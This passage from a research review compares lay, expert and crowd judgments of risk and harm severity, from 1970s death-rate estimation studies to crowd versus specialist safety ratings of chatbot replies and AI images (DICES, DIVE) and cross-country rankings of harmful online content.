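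The number that people saw first also affected their estimates. The group told about 50,000 road deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. This is an example of anchoring, in which people start from a number they are given and adjust too little. The wording of a question can have an even larger effect. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment on how deadly influenza is. People who estimated the death rate directly gave an average of 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000, which is more than 60 times lower than the first group's.

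### Shared errors

The participants' estimates would have looked much better if judged only by how well the participants agreed. In the paired comparisons, the students and League members tended to err on the same pairs and in the same direction. After allowing for the general compression, the correlation between the two groups' remaining errors was 0.90. For instance, 80% of the students and 77% of the League members thought that accidents killed more people than stroke, when in fact stroke killed 85% more.

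Averaging the students' answers removed some individual error but not the errors they shared. The median correlation between a student's ratios and the true ratios was 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.69 for the averaged answers. The averaged answers still overestimated deaths from accidents relative to deaths from stroke, putting them about 25 times as high.

Many of the shared errors involved overestimating dramatic causes of death, such as floods, tornadoes and homicide, compared with undramatic causes of similar frequency, such as asthma and diabetes. One explanation is the availability heuristic, a habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. News coverage makes some examples easier to recall. Over 184 days, the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon, reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide killed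 more people than homicide.

A follow-up study, which Slovic and colleagues summarize, found similar patterns of coverage in two newspapers on opposite coasts. Even after controlling for the true number of deaths, people's estimates correlated at 0.89 and 0.85 with the deaths reported in the two papers. This suggests that news coverage distorts estimates, but Slovic and colleagues point out that newspapers may also print more about what their readers already fear.

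Warning people about these biases did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed new participants the average answers to 19 badly misjudged pairs and asked them to give better answers. Some participants also read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories distort judgment. About 54% of their answers were closer to the truth than the old average, compared with 52% for participants who didn't read it.

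### Mistaken facts or a broader idea of risk

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein supplied both of the main interpretations of lay risk ratings. In *Facts vs. Fears*, they stress that people misjudge the facts with great confidence. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had picked the more common cause of death, they were right only 73% of the time. In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (1985), they also describe lay people's idea of risk as "much richer than that held by most technical experts". It includes dread, the potential for catastrophe and the danger to future generations, which an annual death count leaves out.

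Suppose one chemical plant kills ten people every year in small accidents, while another has one accident every thousand years, on average, that kills 10,000. Both kill an average of ten people a year, so their expected harm is equal. But someone who considers the second plant worse isn't necessarily mistaken. They may think losing an entire town is worse than losing the same number of people one by one, because nobody is left to rebuild it.

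There is good evidence for both interpretations. The estimates in the table above are factual errors, since a broader idea of risk can't explain why people estimated 25,900 deaths from heart disease when the actual number was 738,000. But factual errors alone don't explain the risk ratings, because people's ratings departed from their own estimates of deaths. Factual errors and a broader idea of risk can also be hard to separate in a single rating. Someone may have good reasons to give extra weight to catastrophes, but apply that weight to an accident they wrongly expect to kill 100,000 people.

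The broader idea of risk is a better reason to respect lay people's values than to accept their answers. The instructions asked about the risk of dying, so a person who ranked a hazard higher because it was involuntary was answering a different question, though the concern may have been reasonable.

Using official estimates to correct lay people assumes that those estimates are right. For nuclear power, a later government review concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. Slovic and colleagues also describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but the true height fell outside all seven ranges. Slovic and colleagues therefore decline to say whether supporters or opponents of nuclear power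 had judged its risks more accurately.

### Whether experts judge more accurately

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately, although researchers had generally accepted both claims for years. They also found that the early studies had weak methods and that, in later ones, the experts and lay people also differed in social background.

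When experts rate a technology as safer than the public does, the difference may reflect their backgrounds and have little to do with their training. Hakes and Viscusi (2004) cite an analysis of four hazards, including aviation accidents and house fires, in which women, Black people, younger people and people with less education reported more dread. Experts in many technical fields are disproportionately men, and nearly all are highly educated. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. In that study, 93% of the experts and 63% of the lay participants were male, and 88% of the experts and 41% of the lay participants were highly educated.

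The evidence on accuracy was even thinner, because most of the nine studies had not checked it. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports that only the Slovic group had done so, with its 15 experts. Rowe and Wright's review is therefore a strong objection to treating expert superiority as established, but much weaker evidence that experts and lay people are equally accurate.

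In 2002, Wright, Bolger and Rowe ran a new test comparing insurance underwriters, who assess such risks for a living, with university students. The underwriters were a larger and more uniform group than the original 15 experts, and the task was close to their normal work. The researchers asked directly how likely people were to die from various conditions, and how likely they were to die if they already had the condition, rather than asking about "risk". The second question comes close to severity in the sense used here, because it leaves out how common the condition is.

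The underwriters' professional experience helped them do slightly better on several measures. Both groups ranked the causes of death fairly well, but overestimated the chances of death on both questions. They also understated the ratios between more and less likely causes, much as Lichtenstein's participants had done 24 years earlier.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the sceptics, because it removes the ambiguity in the word "risk" that may have widened the gap in *Rating the Risks*. But it covers only one profession, and students are only one kind of lay person. Underwriters may also have less chance to learn from their mistakes than their job suggests, since decades can pass before an applicant dies.

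Thomson and colleagues found a clearer advantage for experts. They compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots, who averaged 2,412 hours of flying, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. To limit differences in background, they chose only Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and army aviation school. Everyone rated the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident, such as power loss and bird strikes, from 0 to 100.

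On average, a pilot's ratings had a correlation of 0.29 with how often the incidents had occurred, compared with −0.04 for a trainee's. The pilots gave significantly lower ratings than the trainees did to five kinds of incident, including all three that were absent from the accident record. The trainees were not quite lay people, so the gap between pilots and the general public might be wider.

But a correlation of 0.29 is low for pilots with more than 2,000 hours of flying. (It is an average of individual correlations, so it isn't comparable with the 0.92 for the 15 experts' averaged ratings.) Part of the reason is that the pilots considered severity as well as likelihood when rating riskiness, while the researchers compared those ratings with likelihood alone. Among equally common incidents, the pilots gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill someone. The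 incident record was also a rough standard. The published percentages fit a total of just 81 incidents, so an incident type's rank could depend on two or three events.

The most useful explanation for these mixed results is that experience helps only under certain conditions. Wright and colleagues argue that experts judge well when the task resembles their work and when they have had good data and feedback to learn from. US weather forecasters meet both conditions, since they make frequent predictions and soon find out whether they were right. For some kinds of weather, they have beaten the available statistical methods. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but in one study they were no better calibrated than lay people when estimating how often certain hands occur, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track. Pilots see fewer outcomes than forecasters, but they receive and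 discuss a detailed report on every accident.

By this argument, a doctor in a poisons unit should judge the severity of a chatbot's advice about an overdose better than a lay rater, because the doctor has seen what happens to patients. A virologist estimating how many people an engineered pathogen would kill has had no such feedback, so being a virologist doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

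Wright, Bolger and Rowe repeated the sceptical conclusion in 2009. More recent replications have concentrated on public perceptions. Fox-Glassman and Weber's *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) revisited the first psychometric study, published by Fischhoff, Slovic and others in 1978. Sokolowska and Rey's *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (2025) set out to replicate both studies. The participants in the 1978 study were all members of the League of Women Voters, so repeating it can show whether public perceptions have lasted, but not whether experts are more accurate.

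### From whole technologies to a single AI output

The number of people a technology kills in a year depends on how many people use it, how often something goes wrong and how many die each time. Cars are near the top of the list largely because so many people drive. Annual deaths are therefore much closer to a country's total expected harm than to severity. The 0.92 for experts and the 0.50 for students do not predict how well toxicologists or a crowd would rate a recipe for poison. Public surveys about AI risk have a similar limitation, because they also ask about the technology as a whole.

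Lay people's attention to disasters could be an advantage when they rate severity. Ranking nuclear power first because one accident might kill thousands of people, as a League member might, would be sensible if the question were about severity rather than annual deaths. This attention becomes a problem if a developer treats the ratings as estimates of expected harm. Raters also need to know roughly how bad the worst accident would be, and the estimates for nuclear power suggest that many people don't.

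People ranked 41 causes of death well, but crowd raters may not rank a set of AI outputs as well. Participants could easily place cancer above botulism, and crowd raters would probably find it just as easy to place instructions for a nerve agent above bad advice about a cold. But a developer may need them to distinguish between 50 replies about household chemicals. If these differ in severity by less than a factor of two, the paired-comparison results give little reason to expect raters to order them correctly, even if the panel is large and its members agree.

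Crowd raters probably compress differences in the severity of AI harms too. Lichtenstein's participants could write any number they liked, yet their estimates differed by a factor of a few hundred or less when the true frequencies differed by a factor of more than 350,000. Most crowd raters know even less about the effects of a nerve agent than those students knew about heart disease. A scale from 0 to 4 adds its own compression, but a developer who replaces it with an open-ended scale shouldn't expect the ratings to match the true proportions.

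Unlike the participants in the 1970s studies, raters of AI outputs have a text to read, so they don't have to rely entirely on what they remember from the news. If a reply plainly urges someone to take 50 tablets, they can see the danger. When the text doesn't reveal the danger, they have to rely on what comes to mind. The research on causes of death suggests that they would then overrate replies about bombs and murder compared with equally harmful replies about insulin doses or giving up alcohol. None of these studies tested that prediction on AI outputs, but a developer could easily do so by having the same raters score vivid and dull replies that domain experts consider equally severe.

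## Comparing crowd raters with safety specialists on chatbot and image outputs

The DICES conversations and the DIVE images allow a direct comparison of crowd raters with policy specialists. The crowd passed many DICES replies that specialists considered unsafe, but it also reported bias in many DIVE images that specialists passed.

### Chatbot conversations in DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, started with about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They picked 350 for a subset called DICES-350, half already labelled safe and half unsafe. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, in roughly equal numbers from 12 combinations of age group and ethnicity. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations.

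The form had 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". The specialist labels came from the company's trust-and-safety staff, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. One specialist labelled each conversation and five others checked the label.

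Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the two sets of judgments. They left out 19 raters whose work looked careless, for example because they had answered suspiciously fast, and took the majority verdict of the other 104:

| | Specialists: safe | Specialists: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The crowd and the specialists disagreed about 34% of the conversations, and in nearly nine out of ten of those disagreements the crowd was more lenient. (One sentence in the paper, repeated in a shorter version by Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Moving Beyond "Gold Data" in AI Safety Evaluation*, describes the 4% the wrong way round. The tables in both papers and Aroyo and colleagues' description agree with the figures above.)

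Measured against the specialists' labels, the crowd majority found only 40% of the unsafe conversations and raised false alarms on 8% of the safe ones. Kappa for the majority verdict works out at 0.32, and Wang and colleagues report a similar measure of 0.20 between individual raters and the specialists. Rare labels can't explain these low values, because half the conversations were unsafe. The scoring rule can't explain the crowd's leniency either, because a rater had 16 chances to say "yes" and needed only one to count a conversation as unsafe, which should have made the crowd look stricter.

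Unsafe replies are much rarer in ordinary use. If 10 of every 1,000 replies were unsafe and the crowd's error rates stayed the same, a majority vote would catch 4 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 79 safe replies. In practice, the crowd would probably raise fewer false alarms, because most ordinary conversations are more obviously harmless than failed attempts to provoke a chatbot.

The crowd's 40% recall is for policy violations of any severity, and some of the violations it missed were minor. In one conversation, a user was excited about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July, and the chatbot chose a type of firework to go with its name. Specialists called this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. In another, a user asked why Asian people are "so scrawny", and the chatbot said it wasn't the best one to ask and asked why the user wanted to know. Specialists labelled this as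 bias, but 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. A lay rater could reasonably see little danger in either reply. Wang and colleagues argue that such disagreements reflect different expertise, in company policy and in lived experience, and are not simply errors by the crowd.

### Agreement by topic

The crowd agreed with the specialists much more on some topics than on others. For each topic, Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the crowd's average verdict and the specialists' label across conversations. It ranged from about 0.96 for violence and gore to 0.25 for personal insults. Drugs and alcohol, health, and money also had some of the highest correlations, while sexism and religion had some of the lowest.

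The order of the topics is less certain than those figures suggest, because the violent group contained between 6 and 14 conversations and most confidence intervals overlapped. After Wang and colleagues corrected for testing many topics, only the correlations for health, race, violence and politics were statistically significant.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the crowd catches the violations. Suppose specialists call two of four conversations unsafe. If 45% and 40% of raters call those two unsafe, and 5% and 10% say the same of the other two, the correlation is 0.99, yet a majority vote would label all four safe. The raters have ranked the conversations almost correctly, but the 50% cutoff is too high. A developer could instead send any conversation that at least 30% of raters call unsafe to a specialist. Changing the cutoff wouldn't help much if the correlation were low.

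Low correlations can have different causes. For personal insults, the share of raters who said "unsafe" varied widely between conversations, regardless of the specialists' ratings. For sexism, that share was fairly steady, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the crowd and the specialists consistently disagreed about what counts as sexist, and that random noise was not the main cause of the low correlation.

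The reasons people gave for calling a reply unsafe suggest the same. Specialists cited bias over inherited attributes, such as race, for 24.6% of conversations, compared with 11.6% for the crowd. The figures for bias over gender or sexuality were 11.5% and 2.8%. The crowd more often cited harmful advice. The two groups cited breaches of company policy about equally often, but mostly for different conversations (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.66 for harmful content).

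DICES provides little evidence on whether the crowd recognises the worst cases. Researchers graded each conversation as benign, debatable, moderate or extreme, but the crowd judged only whether it was safe or unsafe. The crowd and the specialists agreed more closely at the two ends of the scale than in the middle. However, the grades described the whole conversation, while the raters judged only the last reply. In one "extreme" conversation, the user mocked the speech of immigrant workers and the chatbot answered blandly that translation was improving. 49% of raters called the reply unsafe and 43% called it safe. They may have recognised the racism and disagreed only about whether the chatbot had done anything wrong.

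### AI-generated images in DIVE

In DIVE, the crowd did use a graded scale, from 0 to 4. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited raters from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, and kept 637 after quality checks. The raters judged 1,000 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the image an AI model generated from it. Each rater scored about 50 pairs, so each pair received about 32 ratings.

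The raters all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, had some education beyond school and had agreed to take part in studies with harmful content, so they were not a cross-section of the public. People who find such images very upsetting may have stayed away, which would lower the average scores.

Inter-rater reliability was only 0.24, partly because Rastogi and colleagues favored images on which earlier verdicts were divided. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge in which participants wrote innocent-looking prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. Each prompt-image pair came with six verdicts, one from the participant who had submitted it as unsafe and five from policy specialists. The researchers first chose pairs with three "unsafe" verdicts, then those with two or four, and took more one-sided pairs only when they ran short.

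| "Unsafe" verdicts out of six | Pairs in Adversarial Nibbler | Pairs in DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the submitter alone) | 1,768 | 366 |
| 2 | 447 | 228 |
| 3 | 219 | 165 |
| 4 | 196 | 134 |
| 5 | 281 | 52 |
| 6 | 2,308 | 55 |

Unanimous violations made up 44% of the original collection but under 6% of DIVE. Leaving out most of the clear cases lowers agreement, because people find it easier to agree about images that are plainly harmful. The reliability of 0.24 is therefore a poor guide to how well crowd raters would agree on a random batch of images. (The images were not all contested, though. On 366 pairs, every specialist disagreed with the submitter.)

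Nor does 0.24 mean that the crowd's averages are mostly noise. The average of 32 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.91.

### Bias that specialists passed

To compare the crowd with the specialists, Rastogi and colleagues gave each image a single crowd score. They took the higher of each rater's two harm scores (one for harm to the rater, one for harm to other people) and then used the most common value across raters. They counted an image as unsafe if its crowd score reached a cutoff, and tried several cutoffs. They then checked how many of these unsafe images the majority of specialists had called safe.

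Specialists missed a large share of the images that the crowd found biased, and a smaller share of those with sexual or violent content. Two automated classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also missed much of the bias. Specialists and classifiers rarely agreed that a biased image was unsafe:

| Suspected violation | Pairs | Specialists and both classifiers said safe | All three said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
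| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

The prompts in the bias group, which included "a group of typical scientists" and "beautiful secretary", help to explain the difference. If a generator draws the scientists as white men, a specialist looking for hateful imagery may well pass the picture because nothing in it is shocking, while someone tired of that stereotype may flag it.

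Two of the study's methods make the specialists look more lenient than they probably are. When choosing pairs, Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to those where specialists had outvoted the submitter, for instance taking pairs with two "unsafe" verdicts before pairs with four. A majority of specialists had called 53% of the original collection unsafe, but only 24% of the pairs in DIVE. The study also used the higher of each rater's two scores, which makes the crowd look stricter. An image could count as missed by specialists even if no rater personally objected to it, as long as most thought others would.

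These methods applied to all three kinds of content, so the contrast between bias and the other two is better evidence than the overall miss rate. It suggests that the specialists' rules covered stereotypes less well than nudity and gore, or that the specialists applied them less well to stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the specialists' ages, genders or ethnicities, so they couldn't tell whether policy training or social background caused the gap.

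### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Raters in DIVE answered two questions about each image: how harmful they found it, and how harmful other people would find it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, compared the answers and found that every group gave higher scores for other people:

| Group | Harm to self (mean, 0–4) | Harm to others (mean, 0–4) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
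| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

(Some gaps differ from the printed means by 0.01 because of rounding.)

The gaps between groups depended on whether raters were judging harm to themselves or harm to others. The average scores of the five ethnic groups spanned 0.39 points for harm to self, but only 0.20 for harm to others. White raters and men were less bothered by the images, but they seem to have known that other people would mind.

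The researchers tested whether women and non-white raters gave higher scores because many of the images showed people like them. They removed the 350 sexual or gender-related pairs and compared men with women again, then removed the 200 pairs about race or nationality and compared white with non-white raters. The gaps hardly changed, so how often the images showed a rater's own group was not their main cause.

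It is less clear which question produces more consistent answers. *Just a Strange Pic* says raters were more consistent about harm to themselves, but its figures show higher agreement about harm to others (0.66, compared with 0.57), so either the statement or the figures must be wrong.

Both questions are about how people would react to seeing the image, which is closer to offensiveness than to severity. A rater could truthfully say that reading instructions for a poisoning did them no harm.

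The raters' comments show that their scores reflected more than harm. Some raters treated a badly drawn face as disturbing, and one thought a distorted face was "indicative of pain". Others judged the prompt instead of the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Nudity seemed to distract some raters from stereotypes in the same image. The comments can't show how common these habits were, because a third of the raters left none and 90 left more than 20 each.

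### Testing whether higher scores mean worse violations

Mishra and colleagues turned each of their two requirements for the order of a rater's scores into a measure. Both of these "responsiveness metrics" need a reference standard that labels each item as a violation ($U=1$) or not ($U=0$). The calculation starts with two quantities for each possible score $s$:

$$\text{Precision}(s) = P(U=1 \mid S=s) \qquad \text{Recall}(s) = P(S=s \mid U=1)$$

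Precision for a given score is the share of items with exactly that score that are violations. Recall is the share of all violations that received exactly that score.

The first measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether each step up the scale brings a higher chance of a violation. For each score, it compares the precision with the best precision found lower down the scale:

$$Y_{so}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left\{\text{Precision}(s) - \max_{0 \le j \le i}\text{Precision}(j)\right\}$$

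For a score of 2, for example, the analyst subtracts the precision of 0 from the precision of 2, subtracts the higher of the precisions of 0 and 1 from the precision of 2, and adds the two results. If a lower score has a higher precision, some of these terms are negative and reduce the total. The analyst adds up $Y_{so}$ for all the scores and divides by the largest possible total, which is 6 on a scale from 0 to 4. Totals below zero count as zero.

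The second measure, weighted recall area, tests whether the scores separate violations from everything else:

$$Y_d(s) = P(S<s \mid U=0) \times \text{Recall}(s)$$

Adding this up over all scores gives the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violation. A tie counts as a failure, so someone who picked scores uniformly at random would get 0.4.

Suppose a rater scores 50 chatbot replies, giving each score to 10 of them, and a specialist says that 20 of the 50 are violations:

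| Score | Violations out of 10 | Precision | $Y_{so}$ | Recall | Non-violations with a lower score | $Y_d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 30% | 0.045 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 53% | 0.080 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 77% | 0.230 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 90% | 0.315 |
| Total | 20 | | 3.0 | 1.00 | | 0.67 |

The monotonic precision area is 3.0 / 6 = 0.50 and the weighted recall area is 0.67. Mishra and colleagues combine the two with a harmonic mean, giving 0.57. The table also shows that outputs this rater scores 2 are no more likely to be violations than outputs scored 1, so a developer gains nothing by treating the two scores differently.

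These measures test the order of the scores, not their size. A rater gets the maximum monotonic precision area if the outputs they score 0, 1 or 2 are never violations and the outputs they score 3 or 4 always are. If precision rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the five scores, which many people would consider the ideal use of the scale, the area is only 0.83.

The specialists' labels also measure severity only indirectly, because specialists mark an output as "unsafe" without rating how unsafe it is. Mishra and colleagues assume that specialists differ in strictness, so that only the strict ones label a mild violation "unsafe", while nearly all of them label a severe one that way. They therefore use each specialist's label separately instead of taking a majority. This is reasonable if specialists disagree mainly about how severe a violation must be to count as unsafe. It fails when a harm is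 grave but hard to spot, because only one of the five specialists may notice a dangerous medical error, while all five may flag a crude insult.

### How the reference standard changes the results

When Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to DIVE, which raters seemed least responsive to severity depended on whose judgments they were compared with. Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision area when compared with the specialists, although they separated violations from other images about as well as everyone else. Black raters had the lowest results on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd.

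The Black raters' scores were the same in both comparisons. A developer who used the crowd as the standard and dropped the raters who agreed with it least would have removed people whose scores matched the specialists' labels comparatively well. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the specialists' guidelines may cover harms to historically marginalised groups better than the crowd's collective judgment. They didn't test this explanation, and they warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

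The type of content mattered more than the rater's ethnicity. These are the monotonic precision areas against the specialists' labels:

| Raters | Sexual | Violent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| White | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

Every group did worst on bias, where the five groups were within about 0.03 of one another. A developer can therefore infer more about whether specialists would object from a score of 3 for a sexual image than from a 3 for a stereotype.

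### How much demographic differences matter

Scores in DIVE differ modestly between demographic groups. Rastogi and colleagues compared scores after allowing for the topic of the image and the raters' other characteristics. The probability that a Black rater would score personal harm higher than a white rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and barely above 0.50 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. Young Black raters agreed with one another more than any other group examined, yet their inter-rater reliability was only 0.33. Most disagreement is therefore between people of the same age and ethnicity.

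A modest average difference can still change the verdict in particular cases. In one DICES conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user got back. Specialists called this unsafe, as did 71% of Black raters, 70% of Latinx raters and 59% of Asian raters, but only 44% of white raters. A panel of only white raters might well have judged it safe.

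Rastogi and colleagues estimated how often small panels from different groups would disagree about an image. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and looked for images that one panel would usually flag and the other would usually pass. Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 biased images that the other raters passed, about 5% to 6% of the images in that category.

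Results for particular groups often don't carry over from one study to another. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 lay raters scored the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters who had experienced more online toxicity gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity did not predict scores on their own, but they affected how much weight raters gave to harm to children. Another study, summarised in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), found that men rated chatbot replies as less toxic than women did.

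Two analyses of the DIVE ratings differ on how well Generation Z raters match specialists. The earlier one, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), reports that they were the least aligned on violent images. By Mishra and colleagues' combined measure, Generation Z raters did about as well as the oldest group (0.374 and 0.373).

*PluriHarms* most clearly compares how raters and content affect scores. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained about 27%. The exact ratio depends on the prompts, which the researchers chose to range from harmless to extreme, with extra borderline cases. The raters also judged only requests, not a model's replies. Still, a developer should expect plenty of disagreement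 even from a perfectly balanced panel.

### Why the gap changes direction

The gap between lay raters and specialists reverses most clearly on bias. In DICES, specialists reported bias about twice as often as the crowd, or more, but in DIVE they missed much of what the crowd reported. The wording of the rating forms may be part of the reason. The DICES form described unfair bias as inciting hatred against a person or group, and few people would say that of an awkward reply about "scrawny" Asians. DIVE raters only had to judge how harmful an image was, so they could object to a stereotype even if it didn't incite hatred. The researchers also combined the ratings differently. A DICES conversation counted as unsafe only if most raters called it unsafe, while a DIVE image could count as unsafe because raters expected other people to object.

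The content probably matters too. In both datasets, the crowd and the specialists were closer on material whose harm is easy to see, such as gore in conversations and nudity in images. Li and colleagues' raters gave higher scores to prompts about self-harm, crime and harm to children than to prompts about psychological or social harm. Specialists are likely to be stricter when the harm depends on a company rule, as with the fireworks, while the crowd may be stricter when it depends on a stereotype that the rules cover poorly.

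A developer therefore can't correct crowd ratings by adding a fixed amount to every score. Raising all the scores might recover some of the violations that the DICES crowd missed, but it would widen the gap on the biased images in DIVE. A better approach would be to have specialists label a sample of each kind of content and measure each gap separately. If the crowd is stricter than the specialists, someone should also check whether the policy leaves something out.

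Neither dataset was designed to test catastrophic harms, so these corrections would not carry over to them. The DICES conversations came from attempts to provoke an early chatbot, and many were banter. The violent images in DIVE might distress viewers, but a picture of an explosion doesn't help anyone cause one. A crowd's close agreement with specialists about gore is not evidence that the crowd would recognise a workable method for making a pathogen more contagious.

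## How internet users rank the severity of harmful online content

The raters in DICES and DIVE mostly judged a few kinds of material. Research on social media covers a much wider range, from clickbait to terrorism, and some researchers have directly studied how much worse one kind of content is than another. Platforms need to know this because they can't review everything at once. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators for some 2.7 billion users when researchers began studying the question.

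### Putting a price on harmful posts

In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 kinds of content that large platforms prohibit. Each participant rated a random 33 of them, so each kind received about 100 ratings per country.

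Participants imagined seeing an example of each kind on Facebook, such as a post saying that people from a certain country are insects. They then answered three questions:

- How much, if anything, would they fine the person who posted it?
- How much, if anything, should Facebook spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content?
- How upsetting is it, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely"?

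The first two answers were in local currency and could be any number from zero up. The researchers thought a five- or seven-point scale had too few points to separate 66 kinds of content, and that a fixed maximum would hide large differences, a problem known as scale compression. For example, someone who had rated bullying "extremely upsetting", the top of the scale, could not rate child abuse any higher.

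The open-ended questions produced some absurd answers, including a fine of $10^{17}$ dollars. Jiang and colleagues therefore capped the highest 5% of answers. They then rescaled each participant's answers to run from 0 to 550,000, which was the median of the largest numbers that participants had entered:

$$x_{\text{rescaled}} = \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)} \times 550{,}000$$

Here $\min(x)$ and $\max(x)$ are the participant's own lowest and highest answers. If someone's fines ranged from $100 to $1,100, a fine of $600, halfway between them, became 275,000. Each country's severity score for a kind of content was the average of its mean rescaled fine and mean rescaled removal sum in that country.

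### The top, bottom and middle of the rankings

The researchers ranked the 66 kinds of content from 1 (most severe) to 66 and grouped them into nine topics. These are the median ranks for the whole sample and for four of the countries:

| Topic | All | US | India | Egypt | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable groups (such as child exploitation) | 10 | 5.5 | 13 | 18.5 | 9 |
| Financial harm (such as fraud) | 15.5 | 15.5 | 16 | 22 | 17.5 |
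| Mass-scale harm (such as terrorism) | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 42 |
| Self-harm | 28.5 | 30 | 36.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| Violence | 31 | 23 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| Regulated goods (such as drug sales) | 31.5 | 42 | 31 | 48.5 | 31.5 |
| Sexual content | 36 | 32 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 37.5 |
| Other directed harm (such as theft) | 43 | 46.5 | 43 | 43 | 36 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 60.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 61.5 |

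Fraud and similar harms rank above terrorism, which looks odd. However, "mass-scale harm" includes 13 kinds of content, and although participants considered some of them fairly mild, most of the top six in every country came from this category. Every top six also included at least one harm to a vulnerable group. "Engagement abuse", which mostly means clickbait, came last in six countries and second to last in Egypt and Vietnam. Commercial spam and intellectual property infringement were always in the bottom ten.

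Countries disagreed much more about the middle of the list. Rankings of marijuana sales varied the most overall. The highest and lowest national rankings were 45 places apart for sexualised content about minors and for depictions of self-injury. Eighteen of the 66 kinds of content were in the top half of at least one country's ranking and the bottom half of another's.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that countries disagreed far more than they agreed, and that platforms should adapt their moderation to each country. Their correlations suggest more agreement than that. Correlations between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). The researchers also sorted the countries into five clusters, but these were not very distinct. For example, the rankings of the United States and the Philippines, which are in different clusters, were more alike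 (0.84) than those of Vietnam and Indonesia (0.81), which are in the same cluster.

Some of the disagreement about the middle of the ranking is probably noise. In the US results, kinds of content ranked next to each other near the middle differed by only about 2,200 points on the 550,000-point scale. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 150,000, the average of 100 scores would have a standard error of 15,000, enough to move a kind of content about seven places by chance. Chance could therefore easily explain a gap of five places, but it is less likely to explain a gap of 45.

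### How much worse the worst content is

Severity scores rose faster towards the top of the rankings. The researchers fitted an exponential curve for each country:

$$y = Ae^{kx}$$

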